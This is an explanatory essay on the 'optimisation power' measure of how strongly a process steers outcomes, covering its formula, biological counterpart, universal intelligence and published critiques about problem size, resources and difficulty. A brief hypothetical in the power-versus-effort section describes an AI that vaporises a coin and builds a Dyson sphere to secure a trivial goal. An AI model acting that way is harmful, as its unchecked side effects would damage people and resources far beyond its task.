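# Optimisation power: a score on one problem, a general capability, or neither?

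## What is optimisation power, and why ask whether it is one quantity?

Optimisation power is a proposed measure of how strongly a process steers events towards the outcomes it prefers. The score is in bits, and it is higher the less likely an outcome at least as good would have been without the process. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, set out the idea in two blog posts in September and October 2008. He expected readers to ask what he meant by "intelligence", and he wanted to base his answer on a simpler notion that would cover natural selection and whole economies as well as single minds.

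Yudkowsky's September post, *Optimization* (2008), uses a car as its example. A Toyota Corolla contains about 10²⁹ atoms, and almost none of their possible arrangements would make a vehicle. Most of the arrangements that do run would suit a driver less well than the Corolla. For example, shuffling the parts of its air conditioner would almost always produce the same car with a broken air conditioner. The Corolla is not optimal, since faster, safer and cheaper cars are possible, but only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements are at least as good. Yudkowsky proposed to measure how small that fraction is.

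### From an outcome to a number of bits

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) gives the full calculation, which takes three inputs. The first is an outcome space, the set of everything that could have happened. The second is the process's preference ordering, which ranks the outcomes from worse to better without measuring how much better one is than another. The third is a measure on the space, which assigns a size to every outcome. If there are finitely many outcomes and none deserves more weight than the rest, measuring them means counting them.

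Now take the outcome that the process in fact achieved. Add up the sizes of all outcomes that rank as high or higher, and divide by the size of the whole space. The resulting share is the chance that a random draw would have done at least as well. The base-two logarithm of one over this share is the optimisation power:

OP(x) = log₂ (1 / P(y ⪰ x)) = −log₂ P(y ⪰ x)

Here x is the outcome achieved, "y ⪰ x" means y ranks at least as high as x, and P is the measure, scaled so that the whole space has size 1.

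The measure uses a logarithm because the shares get very small. Producing a play as good as Shakespeare's by shuffling the letters of a book would take far more than a trillion tries. Bits keep such numbers manageable because each additional bit halves the share, so ten bits is a share of one in 1,024 and twenty bits is about one in a million.

Suppose a system can bring about any one of eight states, numbered 0 to 7. It ranks state 7 highest and state 0 lowest. Without the system, all eight states would be equally likely.

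| State achieved | States at least as good | Share of the space | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (best) | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 6 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 7 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| 0 (worst) | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The steps are uneven, because going from second best to best adds one bit but going from worst to second worst adds only a fifth of a bit. The score can't be negative, so a system that reliably brought about its least preferred state would score zero.

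A system can also score well by luck. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later attempt to make the idea more rigorous, extends the score from outcomes to actions. It defines the power of an action as the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. By that rule, a system that picks one of the eight states blindly has an optimisation power of about 1.1 bits, the average of the last column. A single good result is therefore weak evidence about the process that produced it, unless the score is large or the process can repeat it.

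Because the scores are logarithms, scores from separate problems can be added. If a system lands in the best quarter of the space on one problem (2 bits) and the best eighth on an unrelated one (3 bits), it has hit 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32 of the combined space, which is 5 bits. This requires the problems to be statistically independent, and it requires "at least as good" on the combined problem to mean at least as good on both parts.

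Suppose instead that the system adds up its state numbers across two eight-state problems and ranks outcomes only by the total. Reaching state 6 on one and state 7 on the other gives 13. Three of the 64 combinations reach 13 or more, compared with the two counted by multiplication, so the joint score drops from 5 bits to about 4.4. The target is bigger because a loss on one problem can now be offset by a gain on the other.

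Yudkowsky also interpreted the number as a measure of how surprising the outcome would be if no optimisation process were present, so that a high score is evidence of one. A commenter on the October post objected that this repeats a familiar mistake about statistical significance. If we know beforehand that any optimiser nearby would score at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. The objection is sound, because using a score as evidence also requires knowing how well an optimiser would probably have done, which the formula does not include.

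### The same formula in biology

Biologists already had this formula, which Jack Szostak and his coworkers introduced in 2003 as "functional information", a way to measure the complexity of molecules such as RNA by what they can do. *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (2007) defines it as −log₂ of the fraction of all possible configurations that perform a given function to at least a stated degree. This is Yudkowsky's measure with all outcomes weighted equally, where the outcomes are configurations ranked by degree of function.

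The chapter's example is a ten-letter message that has to bring the fire brigade to a house on the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. Of the 26¹⁰ (about 141 trillion) possible strings, perhaps a thousand would work, including FIREONMAIN and MAINSTFIRE. That fraction corresponds to about 37 bits, though the chapter gives 36. Many more strings, such as BURNINGNOW, would work less reliably. Accepting this lower degree of function raises the fraction and lowers the number of bits.

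The chapter ties its number to a particular function from the start. A given RNA enzyme scores above zero for the one reaction it speeds up and zero for many others, and the chapter gives no overall figure for the enzyme. The number also isn't a property of whatever produced the enzyme. The name "optimisation power", by contrast, can lead readers to credit the bits to the optimiser and assume they carry over to its next task.

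Researchers in both literatures also admit that nobody can compute the quantity for most things of interest, because that would require knowing how good every possible alternative is. Yudkowsky treated it as an ideal to approximate, as statisticians treat exact Bayesian updating.

### What a ranking leaves out

A preference ordering is enough to score an outcome that has already happened, but not to judge a choice made under uncertainty. Suppose five outcomes are ranked A, B, C, D, E from worst to best, and an agent must choose between two gambles. The first gives a 30 per cent chance of B and a 70 per cent chance of D, and the second gives a 40 per cent chance of A and a 60 per cent chance of E. The ranking does not determine which gamble the agent should prefer, because that depends on how much better E is than D and how much worse A is than B.

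A utility function supplies that by assigning numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher average. *Utility function*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, gives an ice cream example that fits utilities of 0 for none, 5 for vanilla and 8 for chocolate. An agent with these utilities prefers a certain vanilla to an even chance of chocolate or nothing, because the gamble averages only 4. If the chance of chocolate rises to 70 per cent, the gamble averages 5.6 and the agent prefers it.

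Doubling all three numbers, or adding 5 to each, changes none of these choices, so the zero point and the size of the unit are conventions. The choices do fix the ratio between the steps, with the step from vanilla to chocolate being 60 per cent of the step from nothing to vanilla. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* states the general theorem. If an agent's preferences over gambles obey certain axioms, some utility function represents them, and it is unique up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number.

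Yudkowsky suggested that, given a utility function, one can score plans as well as outcomes by counting how many possible plans have an expected utility at least as high as the chosen one. He noted that the scorer has to use some set of probabilities, and that a mind that knows more than the scorer will look weaker than it is.

### From one domain to many

Yudkowsky did not "directly equate intelligence to some number of bits" in an arbitrary domain, as he told a commenter who pointed out that wealth and power also let people reach goals that were unlikely beforehand. He wrote that intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization", and he devoted the next day's post to that phrase. A later index entry for the post, *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, summarises "efficient" as dividing optimisation power by the resources the system needed, or by the optimisation that had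 already gone into building it. "Cross-domain" means that the system can do this on problems of many kinds. He gave no formula for that part, so the definition doesn't specify how to combine a score at chess with a score at bridge-building.

Discussing many domains at once requires a general way to describe problems and the agents that face them. The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science about learning from reward. Legg and Hutter (2007) lay it out in *Universal Intelligence*. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does after each possible history of observations and actions. An environment responds to those actions with observations and, in their version, numerical rewards between 0 and 1. Their formalism identifies the agent with its policy, so it leaves out the hardware the agent runs on and the time it takes to think.

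Their own illustration is a guessing game. Someone tosses two coins, and the player wins both by correctly guessing the number of heads before they land. If the coins are fair, "one" is right half the time, while "none" and "two" are each right a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess "one". If the coins are heavily biased, that policy may be a poor one, and a player who keeps count of past tosses and adjusts will eventually do better. Which policy is better therefore depends on the coins.

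An overall score therefore needs weights on environments, and there are infinitely many environments, so the weights cannot all be equal. The most common proposal gives more weight to simple environments, meaning those with low description complexity, or Kolmogorov complexity. This is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while the shortest program for a long irregular string is usually about as long as the string itself.

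The shortest program for an object depends on the computer that runs it. The computer chosen is a universal machine, which can run any program, including one that imitates another computer. If a program makes machine V behave like machine U, putting it in front of any program written for U gives a program for V. Switching from U to V therefore raises an object's complexity by at most the length of the imitating program, which is the same for every object. Legg and Hutter add that this length is small for reasonable machines. The fixed addition hardly matters for long objects, but for short ones it can exceed the complexity being measured.

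The universal prior turns these lengths into weights. An environment whose shortest description is K bits long gets weight 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit halves the weight. Legg and Hutter defend this using Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then 58. People who answer 10 are giving the simpler rule more weight, and the universal prior does this for every computable environment. No program can compute description complexity in general, so people can only approximate these weights.

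### Four things the number may depend on

The question comes from an early complaint by the commenter Tim Tyler, who wrote in a 2012 thread, *How to measure optimisation power*, that the number is a "per-problem metric" with a name that suggests general capabilities. Stuart Armstrong, who had opened the thread and was defending the measure, agreed that no single optimisation power floats "platonically above the agent". A per-problem score records how well one system did on one stated problem, whereas a general capability is an ability to do well across many. The eight-state example shows several ways a score can change without the system becoming more or less capable in any ordinary sense.

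The problem limits how high a system can score. With eight equally likely outcomes, the maximum is 3 bits, and with 1,024 it is 10 bits. A system that gets the best outcome in both cases looks more than three times as powerful in the larger space, even if that space was no harder to search.

A score also depends on resources and surroundings. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* noted that it is easy to get a taco in Berkeley and hard to get one in a desert, so a person with the same tastes and abilities can score very differently in the two places. Testing AI systems raises the same problem, because scores depend on the budget. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) describes two solutions. Testers can report the score at a level of spending where more money stops helping, or they can fix a target score and report the cost of reaching it. Two systems can rank differently under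 the two methods.

The score also depends on the baseline distribution, the probabilities that outcomes are assumed to have if the system does not optimise. Yudkowsky called it a "prior measure that describes the unoptimized probabilities". In the table, every state had a baseline probability of one in eight. Reaching state 7 would be worth 1 bit if it would have come about half the time anyway, but 10 bits if it would have come about once in 1,024 times. In *Mathematical measures of optimization power*, Alex Altair (2012) rewrote the definition with an explicit probability distribution of this kind but could not work out how to specify it. "Without the optimiser" could mean that its matter is gone, that the matter is present but idle, or that the optimiser never existed.

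Finally, the score depends on the goal. If the ranking in the table is reversed, state 7 falls from 3 bits to none, although nothing in the world has changed. Yudkowsky saw that this could be abused. Someone could flip a coin thirty times, declare that some mind wanted exactly the sequence that came up, and credit that mind with 30 bits. He therefore required that a description of what the mind wants and how capable it is shorten the total description of what one goes on to observe. This rules out goals invented after the fact, but it leaves many real goals, which differ. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's later book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that excellent predictors come to agree because there is only one reality to predict, while excellent steerers often aim for different outcomes.

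None of this makes the number arbitrary. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, a 2023 paper, argues that functional information, the biological version of the measure, depends on the function and the environment but is not subjective for that reason, because one can state both objectively. Likewise, a score of 3 bits for a given system, problem, baseline and ranking is as factual as a runner's time over 100 metres.

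Researchers don't yet know whether optimisation power can be defined without those qualifications. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* cites Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication as grounds for hope, because it turned "information" from a vague word into a quantity measured in bits in many different contexts. The counterpart for optimisation would be an agent-independent measure, a single scale for all agents defined without reference to any one agent's goals, resources or surroundings. Researchers are some way from such a measure. *Defining optimization*, a page from a research group in agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are), reports that the field has no accepted formal definition even of an optimising system.

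Someone who wants a single scale of optimisation power can fix the problem, resources, baseline and goal by convention, as the rules of athletics fix the distance and the wind limit. Every agent then has a rank, but the rank is only as interesting as the convention. Alternatively, they can average over possible problems, resources, baselines and goals, using the universal prior or some other set of weights. Two agents with different strengths may then change places when the weights change, so a defender of the scale has to explain why these weights are the right ones.

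## Does a score on one problem measure the solver or the problem?

In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, the philosopher Toby Ord tried the measure on two tasks, both of which involve producing a string of 10 million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ. In the second, the string has to sound like a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file.

Only two of the 2 to the power of 10 million possible strings pass the first test, all zeros and all ones, so a system that prints either one scores 9,999,999 bits. Many more strings are pleasant songs, so a song scores less. Nobody knows how many there are, but if there were 2 to the power of 100,000, a song would score 9,900,000 bits. Yet a few lines of code can print all zeros, while producing a pleasant song takes a composer or a very large program.

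A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* described two tasks that have the same score but differ greatly in difficulty. The first is subtraction, which means finding the y for which x + y = z, given x and z. The second is satisfiability, which means finding true or false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the whole formula true. Suppose y is a 1,000-bit number, and the formula has 1,000 variables and exactly one solution. A random guess has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of being right on either task, so solving either one scores 1,000 bits. A pocket calculator can be programmed to subtract, but nobody knows a method that solves every such formula quickly. Such a method could also be used to quickly solve every other problem whose answers are quick to check. The commenter saw little use in a definition that rates a subtraction program and a satisfiability program as equally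 powerful.

In the comments on *Optimization*, Tim Tyler complained that the score seemed "more a function of the size of the problem space than anything else". For example, the smallest prime above a million is 1,000,003. Naming it scores 23 bits if the answer can be any whole number up to 10 million, and 33 bits if it can be any whole number up to 10 billion. Similarly, a system that controls a printer and prefers smaller numbers will print 0, which scores 33 bits if the printer has room for ten digits and 66 bits if it has room for twenty.

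Tyler's example was compressing the human genome, which means finding the shortest program that outputs it. He doubted that it matters whether the search covers all programs under one gigabyte or all programs under ten. But if the baseline treats every program as equally likely, the larger limit adds about 72 billion bits to the score for finding the same program.

Shane Legg, Hutter's coauthor on *Universal Intelligence*, gave the general reason for such results in a comment on *Optimization*. Even a very small target in a huge space is easy to hit if the space has a simple structure, such as a smooth slope up to the best point from everywhere. A larger target in a smaller space may be out of reach in practice if the space has no structure or its slopes lead the wrong way. The formula for optimisation power uses only the sizes of sets, so randomly shuffling all the points of a smooth hill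 would make climbing useless without changing any score.

Phil Goetz added a task whose score has no upper limit. The solver has to find the shortest vector, a list of numbers that are all as close to zero as possible. If each entry is a whole number between −1,000 and 1,000, each entry adds about 11 bits to the score. Three entries score 33 bits and a thousand score almost 11,000, but the answer is always to set every entry to zero.

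Another commenter suggested translating hard spaces into easy ones to compare the sizes of their targets fairly. Legg replied that a translation always exists, because one can list the outcomes from best to worst and take the first. But making that list already solves the problem, which leaves nothing to test the optimiser on.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky did not dispute Ord's arithmetic, but argued that the row of identical bits looks easy because people see the pattern at once. In effect, they search through possible programs and find a short one that solves the task, too quickly for it to feel like work. A mind that missed the pattern might struggle over every bit, yet find it easy to sing MP3 files.

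He then supposed that the solver guesses at random and that a black box, a tester whose workings the solver can't see, checks each guess. The first task is harder under those conditions. With the number of songs assumed above, a random guesser would need about 2^99,999 times as many tries to find a row of identical bits as to find a song. He concluded from this that people who call the first task easier cannot be measuring the raw difficulty of optimisation.

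*Measuring Optimization Power* explains that people give little credit for solutions they find obvious, even ones that a chimpanzee or a snail would find very hard. They take a certain level of intelligence for granted and judge how improbable the solution is from there. This is closer to measuring what Yudkowsky called "impressiveness". Defining impressiveness therefore requires describing how humans narrow a search and approach a problem, which Yudkowsky thought was far too complicated to be a starting point. He wanted to define optimisation power first, using random selection, and then construct impressiveness from it.

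The reply also allows that a task can be easy in another sense. Good strings may be rare among all strings, but a program that produces one may turn up early in a list of all programs, starting with the shortest. A program that prints the same bit 10 million times turns up very early. In Yudkowsky's terms, Ord's first task is large at the level of strings but trivial at the "meta-level" of programs.

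Yudkowsky gave Legg a similar answer. Someone who has lost their keys looks first in the most likely places, which is like using a baseline that gives those places more weight. The solutions people call obvious are the ones with the most weight. One could score systems against such a baseline, but Yudkowsky objected that this means "bringing your own intelligence into the problem".

### Does the reply save the measure?

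The black-box argument depends on random guessing as well as a hidden tester. A solver that tries simple strings first will submit all zeros almost immediately, and the black box will accept it. The task is hard only for a solver that guesses at random, which is the baseline. The 9,999,999 bits therefore measure how badly the baseline does, and are the same for every solver that succeeds.

The task also becomes easy if the black box gives more information. Suppose it reports how many neighbouring pairs differ. Flipping every bit from some position to the end of the string switches exactly one pair between matching and differing. A solver that knows nothing else can go through the positions one by one, keeping each flip that lowers the count and undoing the others. It will finish within 10 million tests. The good strings are as rare as before, so the score is unchanged.

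On one problem with a fixed baseline, the score carries some information about solvers, because one that reaches a better outcome never gets fewer bits. But the outcomes already rank the solvers. The bits add how rare each outcome is, which is a fact about the problem, but not how much better one outcome is than another. In *How to measure optimisation power*, Armstrong worried that a solution could be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one and only slightly better. A commenter replied with a problem in which every solution has a value between 0 and 1, and half are worth at least 0.99. One bit is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. The commenter attributed this to the problem, where nearly perfect answers are common, rather than to the solver.

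Yudkowsky also offered the defence that some of these systems are not optimisers. He thought the term "optimisation process" was worth using only for something that reaches the same goal on many occasions and from many starting points. If a coin always lands heads, saying that heads is its goal adds nothing. Likewise, a program that always prints zeros is fully described by its output, and he granted that on a single problem, describing a goal may be little simpler than describing the output. This is a reasonable way to rule out the zero-printing program.

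A program that solves Goetz's task by repeatedly moving each entry a step closer to zero is an optimiser by Yudkowsky's own test. It reaches the shortest vector from any starting point, even if someone changes the entries halfway through, and anyone can raise its score without limit by making the list longer. Yudkowsky had offered the number of bits as a way "to quantify the power of a mind", so a very high score should indicate a powerful mind. Legg objected in his last comment that a very simple algorithm on modest hardware can get such a score.

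Yudkowsky argued for separate names for how hard a problem feels, how much optimisation power a system exerts in solving it, and how much intelligence it uses. This position is consistent and answers the objection that the measure gets difficulty wrong. But it also means that a high score on one problem is not evidence of a capable solver, which was Legg's objection.

Moving up a level, to a list of programs ordered by length, does no better. It separates Ord's pair of tasks, because a program that prints identical bits is much shorter than one that composes music, but it fails to separate subtraction from satisfiability. A program that tries every combination of true and false until the formula comes out true is only a few lines long, so it appears early in the list, as a subtraction program does, and both tasks count as easy. Yet the subtraction program finishes almost instantly, while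 the other might have to try 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Ordering programs by length alone cannot capture this difference in running time.

### Does Deep Blue score once or a thousand times?

Scoring the program instead of the string it printed also shifts the credit from the program to whoever wrote it. The two scores can differ enormously if the program runs many times.

Yudkowsky discussed this using Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He thought Kasparov's effort should be compared with Deep Blue's, not with its programmers', whose counterpart was something like natural selection. Of the two players, he judged Deep Blue the more powerful optimiser. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he wrote that the programmers did their work once, while Deep Blue had to optimise each game individually. Kasparov also had to work to win each game, but the programmers,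 once they had finished, could win as many as they liked by pressing a button. People who know about the program will find a thousand wins no more impressive than writing it.

If random legal moves would beat a certain opponent once in 2¹⁰⁰ games, each win against that opponent scores 100 bits. Scores on independent problems add up, so a thousand wins score 100,000 bits, a thousand times as much as one.

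The baseline could instead pick a whole program at random at the start and use it to play every game. If some program of 8,000 bits beats this opponent every time, random bits will produce that program about once in 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ attempts. A record of a thousand wins is therefore worth at most about 8,000 bits, and the same limit applies to a record of a million wins, because the same program would win the additional games too. Whether Deep Blue's games count once or a thousand times thus depends on whether the baseline draws programs or moves. The formula works with either, and the record of games doesn't determine which to use.

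A later commenter on Yudkowsky's post ran into the same difficulty with a machine that solves an eight-state puzzle. If the machine always leaves the puzzle in the best state, it has scored 3 bits after one run and 6 after two, but it seemed odd to say that it had become stronger. The commenter proposed using "optimisation pressure" for the total the machine has exerted so far and "optimisation power" for the score expected from a single run.

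We have to estimate a machine's expected score from its past runs, and a short record can mislead. A machine that reaches the second-best state twice and the best state once scores 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 bits, an average of 2.3. A machine that reaches the best state nine times in ten, and the second-best otherwise, averages 2.9 bits in the long run, but about one in 36 of its sets of three runs will total 7 bits or less. Longer records solve this problem, though no record can average more than the puzzle's 3 bits.

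Richard Kennaway suggested measuring a rate, in bits per second, in a comment on MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (2012). He immediately objected to his own idea because the rate would be proportional to hardware speed, and nobody can make a desk calculator intelligent by running it a billion times faster.

### Power and effort

A commenter named David compared two landscapes of the same size, one with a single hill and the other with many peaks of different heights. A random guess is equally likely to hit the highest point in both, so reaching it scores the same number of bits. But a solver that only walks uphill will succeed on the first landscape and usually get stuck on a lower peak in the second. David thought a solver that can find the highest of many peaks should count as more powerful.

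Yudkowsky classed this as an attempt to measure effort, which he was not trying to do. Effort depends on the search method, and structure that helps one method may not help another. For example, the solutions that are close together for a human engineer differ from those that are close together for natural selection, which has to work through changes to DNA. He also used checkers as an example, because researchers had recently written a program that provably plays the game perfectly from the usual starting position. If a task needs no optimisation once a reliable procedure for it exists, then perfect checkers needs none, which he considered absurd. He considered the program the most powerful optimiser possible for that game, though perhaps not the most efficient.

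A commenter who reread the post years later distinguished power from effort more explicitly, after admitting to having long blurred the two. Other people can observe power from outside, through its effects on the world, without knowing how the search works. Effort is the work a particular search does to find a result, for example the number of rounds it runs multiplied by the work each round takes. In Yudkowsky's formula, power is the rarity of the result.

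A score can be much higher or lower than the solver's work would suggest. Ord's row of identical bits scores high because the result is very rare, but producing it takes almost no work. Another commenter described an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next toss. It vaporises the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures the energy of a whole star) to power an endless search for any sign that the coin survived. All this scores only about 1 bit, because the coin would have failed to land heads about half the time anyway.

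Which quantity to use depends on what you want to know. Someone worried about a system's effects on the world needs to know which outcomes it can bring about, and the coin example shows that rarity can be a poor guide even to that. The AI's side effects are vast, but the score doesn't count them because the AI's goal concerns only the coin.

Choosing between solvers requires knowing how much effort they take. Tyler pointed out that people who work on optimisation already measure this by the cost of a solution, the time it takes or the number of trials. Calculating these measures doesn't require knowing what the unexplored parts of the space contain, and they depend much less on the size of the space. *What is optimization power, formally?*, a 2014 forum post, makes the related criticism that discussions of optimisation power are informally about speed and the capacity to compute, yet ignore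 computational complexity, the mature theory of how much work problems require. One reply to the post proposed "regret", the gap between a solver's payoff and the best possible payoff, with optional limits on running time. Regret would measure the solver's shortcomings on a given problem, but only if the problem has payoffs that can be subtracted.

### Measuring the difficulty of a problem

Different solvers need different amounts of effort, so effort doesn't directly measure the problem. In *Can we measure the difficulty of an optimization problem?*, Alpcan, Everitt and Hutter define difficulty as the least effort the best possible solver would need.

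In their framework, a problem has three parts: a function to maximise, a list of constraints on the permitted inputs, and a number ε that sets how precise the answer must be. The solver can read the function's formula instead of only testing inputs. Their example is to maximise 3x² + x for x between −1 and 1, with ε = 0.001. The answer is x = 1, where the function equals 4.

The example also shows why a solver must do more than give the correct answer. The program "print 1" solves this problem, and for any problem there is some program that prints the right answer. If difficulty were defined by the easiest such program, every problem with a short answer would count as easy. Alpcan and colleagues therefore require a solver to also output a certificate, which is a proof that a computer can check reasonably quickly. The proof for this example is short. The slope of the function is zero only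 at x = −1/6, so the maximum must be there or at one of the two ends, and comparing the function's values at these three points shows that it is at x = 1.

The difficulty of a problem is then

D = min over p of [ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p)]

where p ranges over all programs that output a correct answer with a certificate, ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits and t(p) is the number of steps it takes. As with description complexity, the length is relative to a universal machine.

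Adding a program's length to the logarithm of its running time makes sense because a solver can exchange stored knowledge for search, at a rate of one bit of program for each doubling of the time. Consider the formula with 1,000 variables and one solution. A programmer could write the solution into the program, which adds about 1,000 bits to its length and takes very little time to run. Alternatively, a short program could try all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, which adds about 1,000 to the logarithm of the running time. The sum is about the same in both cases.

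Applied loosely to the earlier tasks, the definition separates them as the critics wanted. The last column leaves out the length of a short fixed program.

| Task | Rarity of the result (bits) | Approximate difficulty (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Row of 10 million identical bits | 9,999,999 | 23 |
| Printing 0 with room for 20 digits | 66 | A few |
| Subtraction with 1,000-bit numbers | 1,000 | 10 |
| Formula with 1,000 variables and one solution | 1,000 | At most about 1,000 |

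The 23 in the first row is the base-two logarithm of 10 million, the number of steps needed to print the string. The last row gives only a maximum, because a particular formula may have a pattern that makes it easy.

Alpcan and colleagues proved several bounds on D. The first comes from exhaustive search. Divide the permitted inputs into a grid of N points, fine enough for the required precision, and test every point. This shows that

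D ≤ k + log₂(N + C)

where k is a constant that is the same for all problems and C is the time it takes to set up the grid. If exactly one grid point is best and all are equally likely in the baseline, log₂ N is Yudkowsky's score for finding it. His number therefore reappears here as part of an upper limit on difficulty, and the true difficulty can be far lower. In the example, a grid with steps of 0.001 has about 2,000 points, or 11 bits. Steps of a billionth would raise this to 31 bits, while the proof by calculus would hardly change.

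A second upper bound is the length of the shortest answer with its certificate, plus a constant, since a program can always print them. Problems with short proofs are therefore never very difficult by this definition. As before, a program could search for the proof instead of storing it, by trying all strings in order of length, and the resulting bound is almost the same.

The lower bound is much weaker. To check a certificate, a computer has to read at least the function and the constraints. If checking is fast, a long problem needs a certificate of some length, and the solver has to spend time printing it. If checking a certificate of length n takes at most d·n^q steps, and the problem is not trivial, then

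D ≥ (1/q) · log₂(length of the problem) − (1/q) · log₂ d

For a problem a million bits long, with d = 1 and q = 2, this guarantees only that the difficulty is at least 10 bits. The upper bounds for the same problem might be in the thousands or millions, so the actual value often remains very uncertain. Alpcan and colleagues also left practical methods of estimating D, and the effects of parallel computing and noise, to later work.

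D is a minimum over all programs, so it describes the problem rather than any particular solver. One could grade a solver by adding its length to the logarithm of its running time and measuring how far the total exceeds D, but on a single problem this penalises generality. A program that solves thousands of formulas is longer than one that contains the answer to a single formula, and its full length is added to its total on every formula.

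A third upper bound on difficulty covers algorithms that work on a whole class of problems. It has a fixed part, which is twice the length of a proof that the algorithm is correct, and a part that varies with the problem, which is mostly the logarithm of the running time. If the same algorithm and proof are used for a thousand problems from the class, the fixed part per problem is a thousandth as large. This saving is a general solver's advantage, and a definition of difficulty for one problem at a time leaves it out.

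## Does the score belong to an algorithm or to a whole system with its resources?

How much an algorithm achieves depends on the machine that runs it and the time available. Tim Tyler and Stuart Armstrong argued about this in *How to measure optimisation power*, a thread Armstrong opened in 2012 to ask whether anyone had a fully defined measure. Tyler replied that Yudkowsky's measure was of little practical use.

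Tyler's main complaint repeated one he had posted under Yudkowsky's *Optimization* in 2008. If a measure ignores the number of trials, the time and the resources used, the "best" algorithm is usually exhaustive search, which tests every candidate and keeps the best. He saw no point in a measure that gives "a brain-dead algorithm full marks".

Armstrong answered that Yudkowsky's measure already accounts for limits on time and memory. An AI that spends all its time calculating, or that has too little memory to finish, never achieves anything and so scores zero. Tyler thought Armstrong had misread the definition, which includes a preference ordering but no limits on resources. Armstrong pointed to the next paragraph, where Yudkowsky counts the states that rank at least as high as the "outcome achieved". Armstrong was right about the text, since the preference ordering only ranks the outcomes,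 and a search that is too slow will not bring about a good one.

Tyler had also asked Armstrong to make sense of Shane Legg's objection that a very simple algorithm can get a huge score. Armstrong accepted that such an algorithm has immense optimisation power, but thought its power would drop close to zero if competent opponents tried to stop it. He agreed with the objection if it was to the idea of a single power floating "platonically above the agent".

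Tyler insisted that exhaustive search wins, and that even with limits on time and resources the score would apply to only one problem. Armstrong replied that an AI using exhaustive search will score zero if someone is going to smash it in a year unless it produces something. Tyler conceded that his objection was "largely ineffectual", because one can build limits on resources into the problem. But he maintained that someone has to specify those limits, since otherwise ten minutes of exhaustive search gets one score and ten years gets another. Armstrong answered by attaching the score to a particular system, made up of the agent, its code, its hardware and the energy available. The definition then fails only for people who want to know the power of an algorithm in the abstract.

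The same program can score much higher after ten years than after ten minutes. Suppose it searches 2⁶⁰ equally likely candidates in no useful order, testing a million per second and keeping the best so far. On average it will score about 30 bits after ten minutes and 49 bits after ten years, because each doubling of the time adds about one bit. Testing every candidate would take about 36,500 years and score 60 bits.

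This program would have an answer whenever the deadline came. Armstrong's score of zero applies only to a program that gives no answer until it has finished, and Tyler's maximum score applies only if the program has time to finish. Between those extremes, the score of exhaustive search depends on how long it runs, so "the optimisation power of exhaustive search" doesn't refer to any single score.

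### The king and the peasant

Armstrong wrote in a later post that his answer gives an idiot king more optimisation power than a brilliant peasant, because other people carry out the king's orders. It also gives a naive search program running across the whole internet more than a much better program running on Colossus, the British codebreaking machine of the Second World War. Armstrong didn't consider this a drawback, because he wanted to know how powerful a system is, not how powerful it could be in other circumstances.

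A foolish king with a loyal army gets a high score, which is reasonable for someone who has to live next to him. But if the army deserts, his score collapses, although he is no more foolish than before. The score describes the king together with his army, and even then it requires a baseline for what the kingdom would have been like without him.

A commenter on *Optimization*, whom others addressed as Will, had raised the same difficulty in 2008. With a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, he thought he might be able to build a motor vehicle. On a desert island he would probably manage only a litter, or maybe a wooden bicycle. Yudkowsky replied that this was one reason he wrote about "optimization processes" rather than just an "optimizer". Building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science as well as the people on the site.

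That explains why the boundary may need to be wide, but not where it should stop. In a later comment, Will imagined two identical computers locked underground on the Moon, running the same software. One has enough energy within reach to get itself out, and the other doesn't. Two identical processes then have unequal power, unless the energy counts as part of the process, in which case they are no longer identical. Will asked how much of the universe he would have to count as part of the process to get a unique answer. Including everything that affected the outcome will eventually include the whole universe, which leaves nothing to compare it with.

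Armstrong also saw a problem with goals. He wrote that a system that wants to compose a brilliant sonnet has more optimisation power than an identical system that wants to compose one while embodied in the Andromeda galaxy. Yet the second system is plausibly more dangerous, since it has more to do to get what it wants. The power ranking confused a commenter, because a sonnet in Andromeda is a smaller target and hitting it should earn more bits.

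Both can be right, depending on what happens and how the system ranks partial success. If the system gets to Andromeda and writes its sonnet there, it scores more than its twin that stayed at home. If it writes the sonnet on Earth and ranks that as complete failure, it scores nothing. If it writes the sonnet on Earth but ranks that as second best, it scores almost the same as its twin, because sonnets in Andromeda are so unlikely at baseline that adding them to the set of outcomes "at least as good" barely enlarges it. Armstrong's example therefore works only for a system that fails to write its sonnet in Andromeda and ranks a sonnet on Earth as complete failure.

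Another commenter objected that scoring achieved outcomes rewards luck, since winning the lottery doesn't make buying the ticket a good decision. Armstrong replied that his post had so far considered only outcomes that were certain, and that under uncertainty one could treat "buy a ticket" as the achievement.

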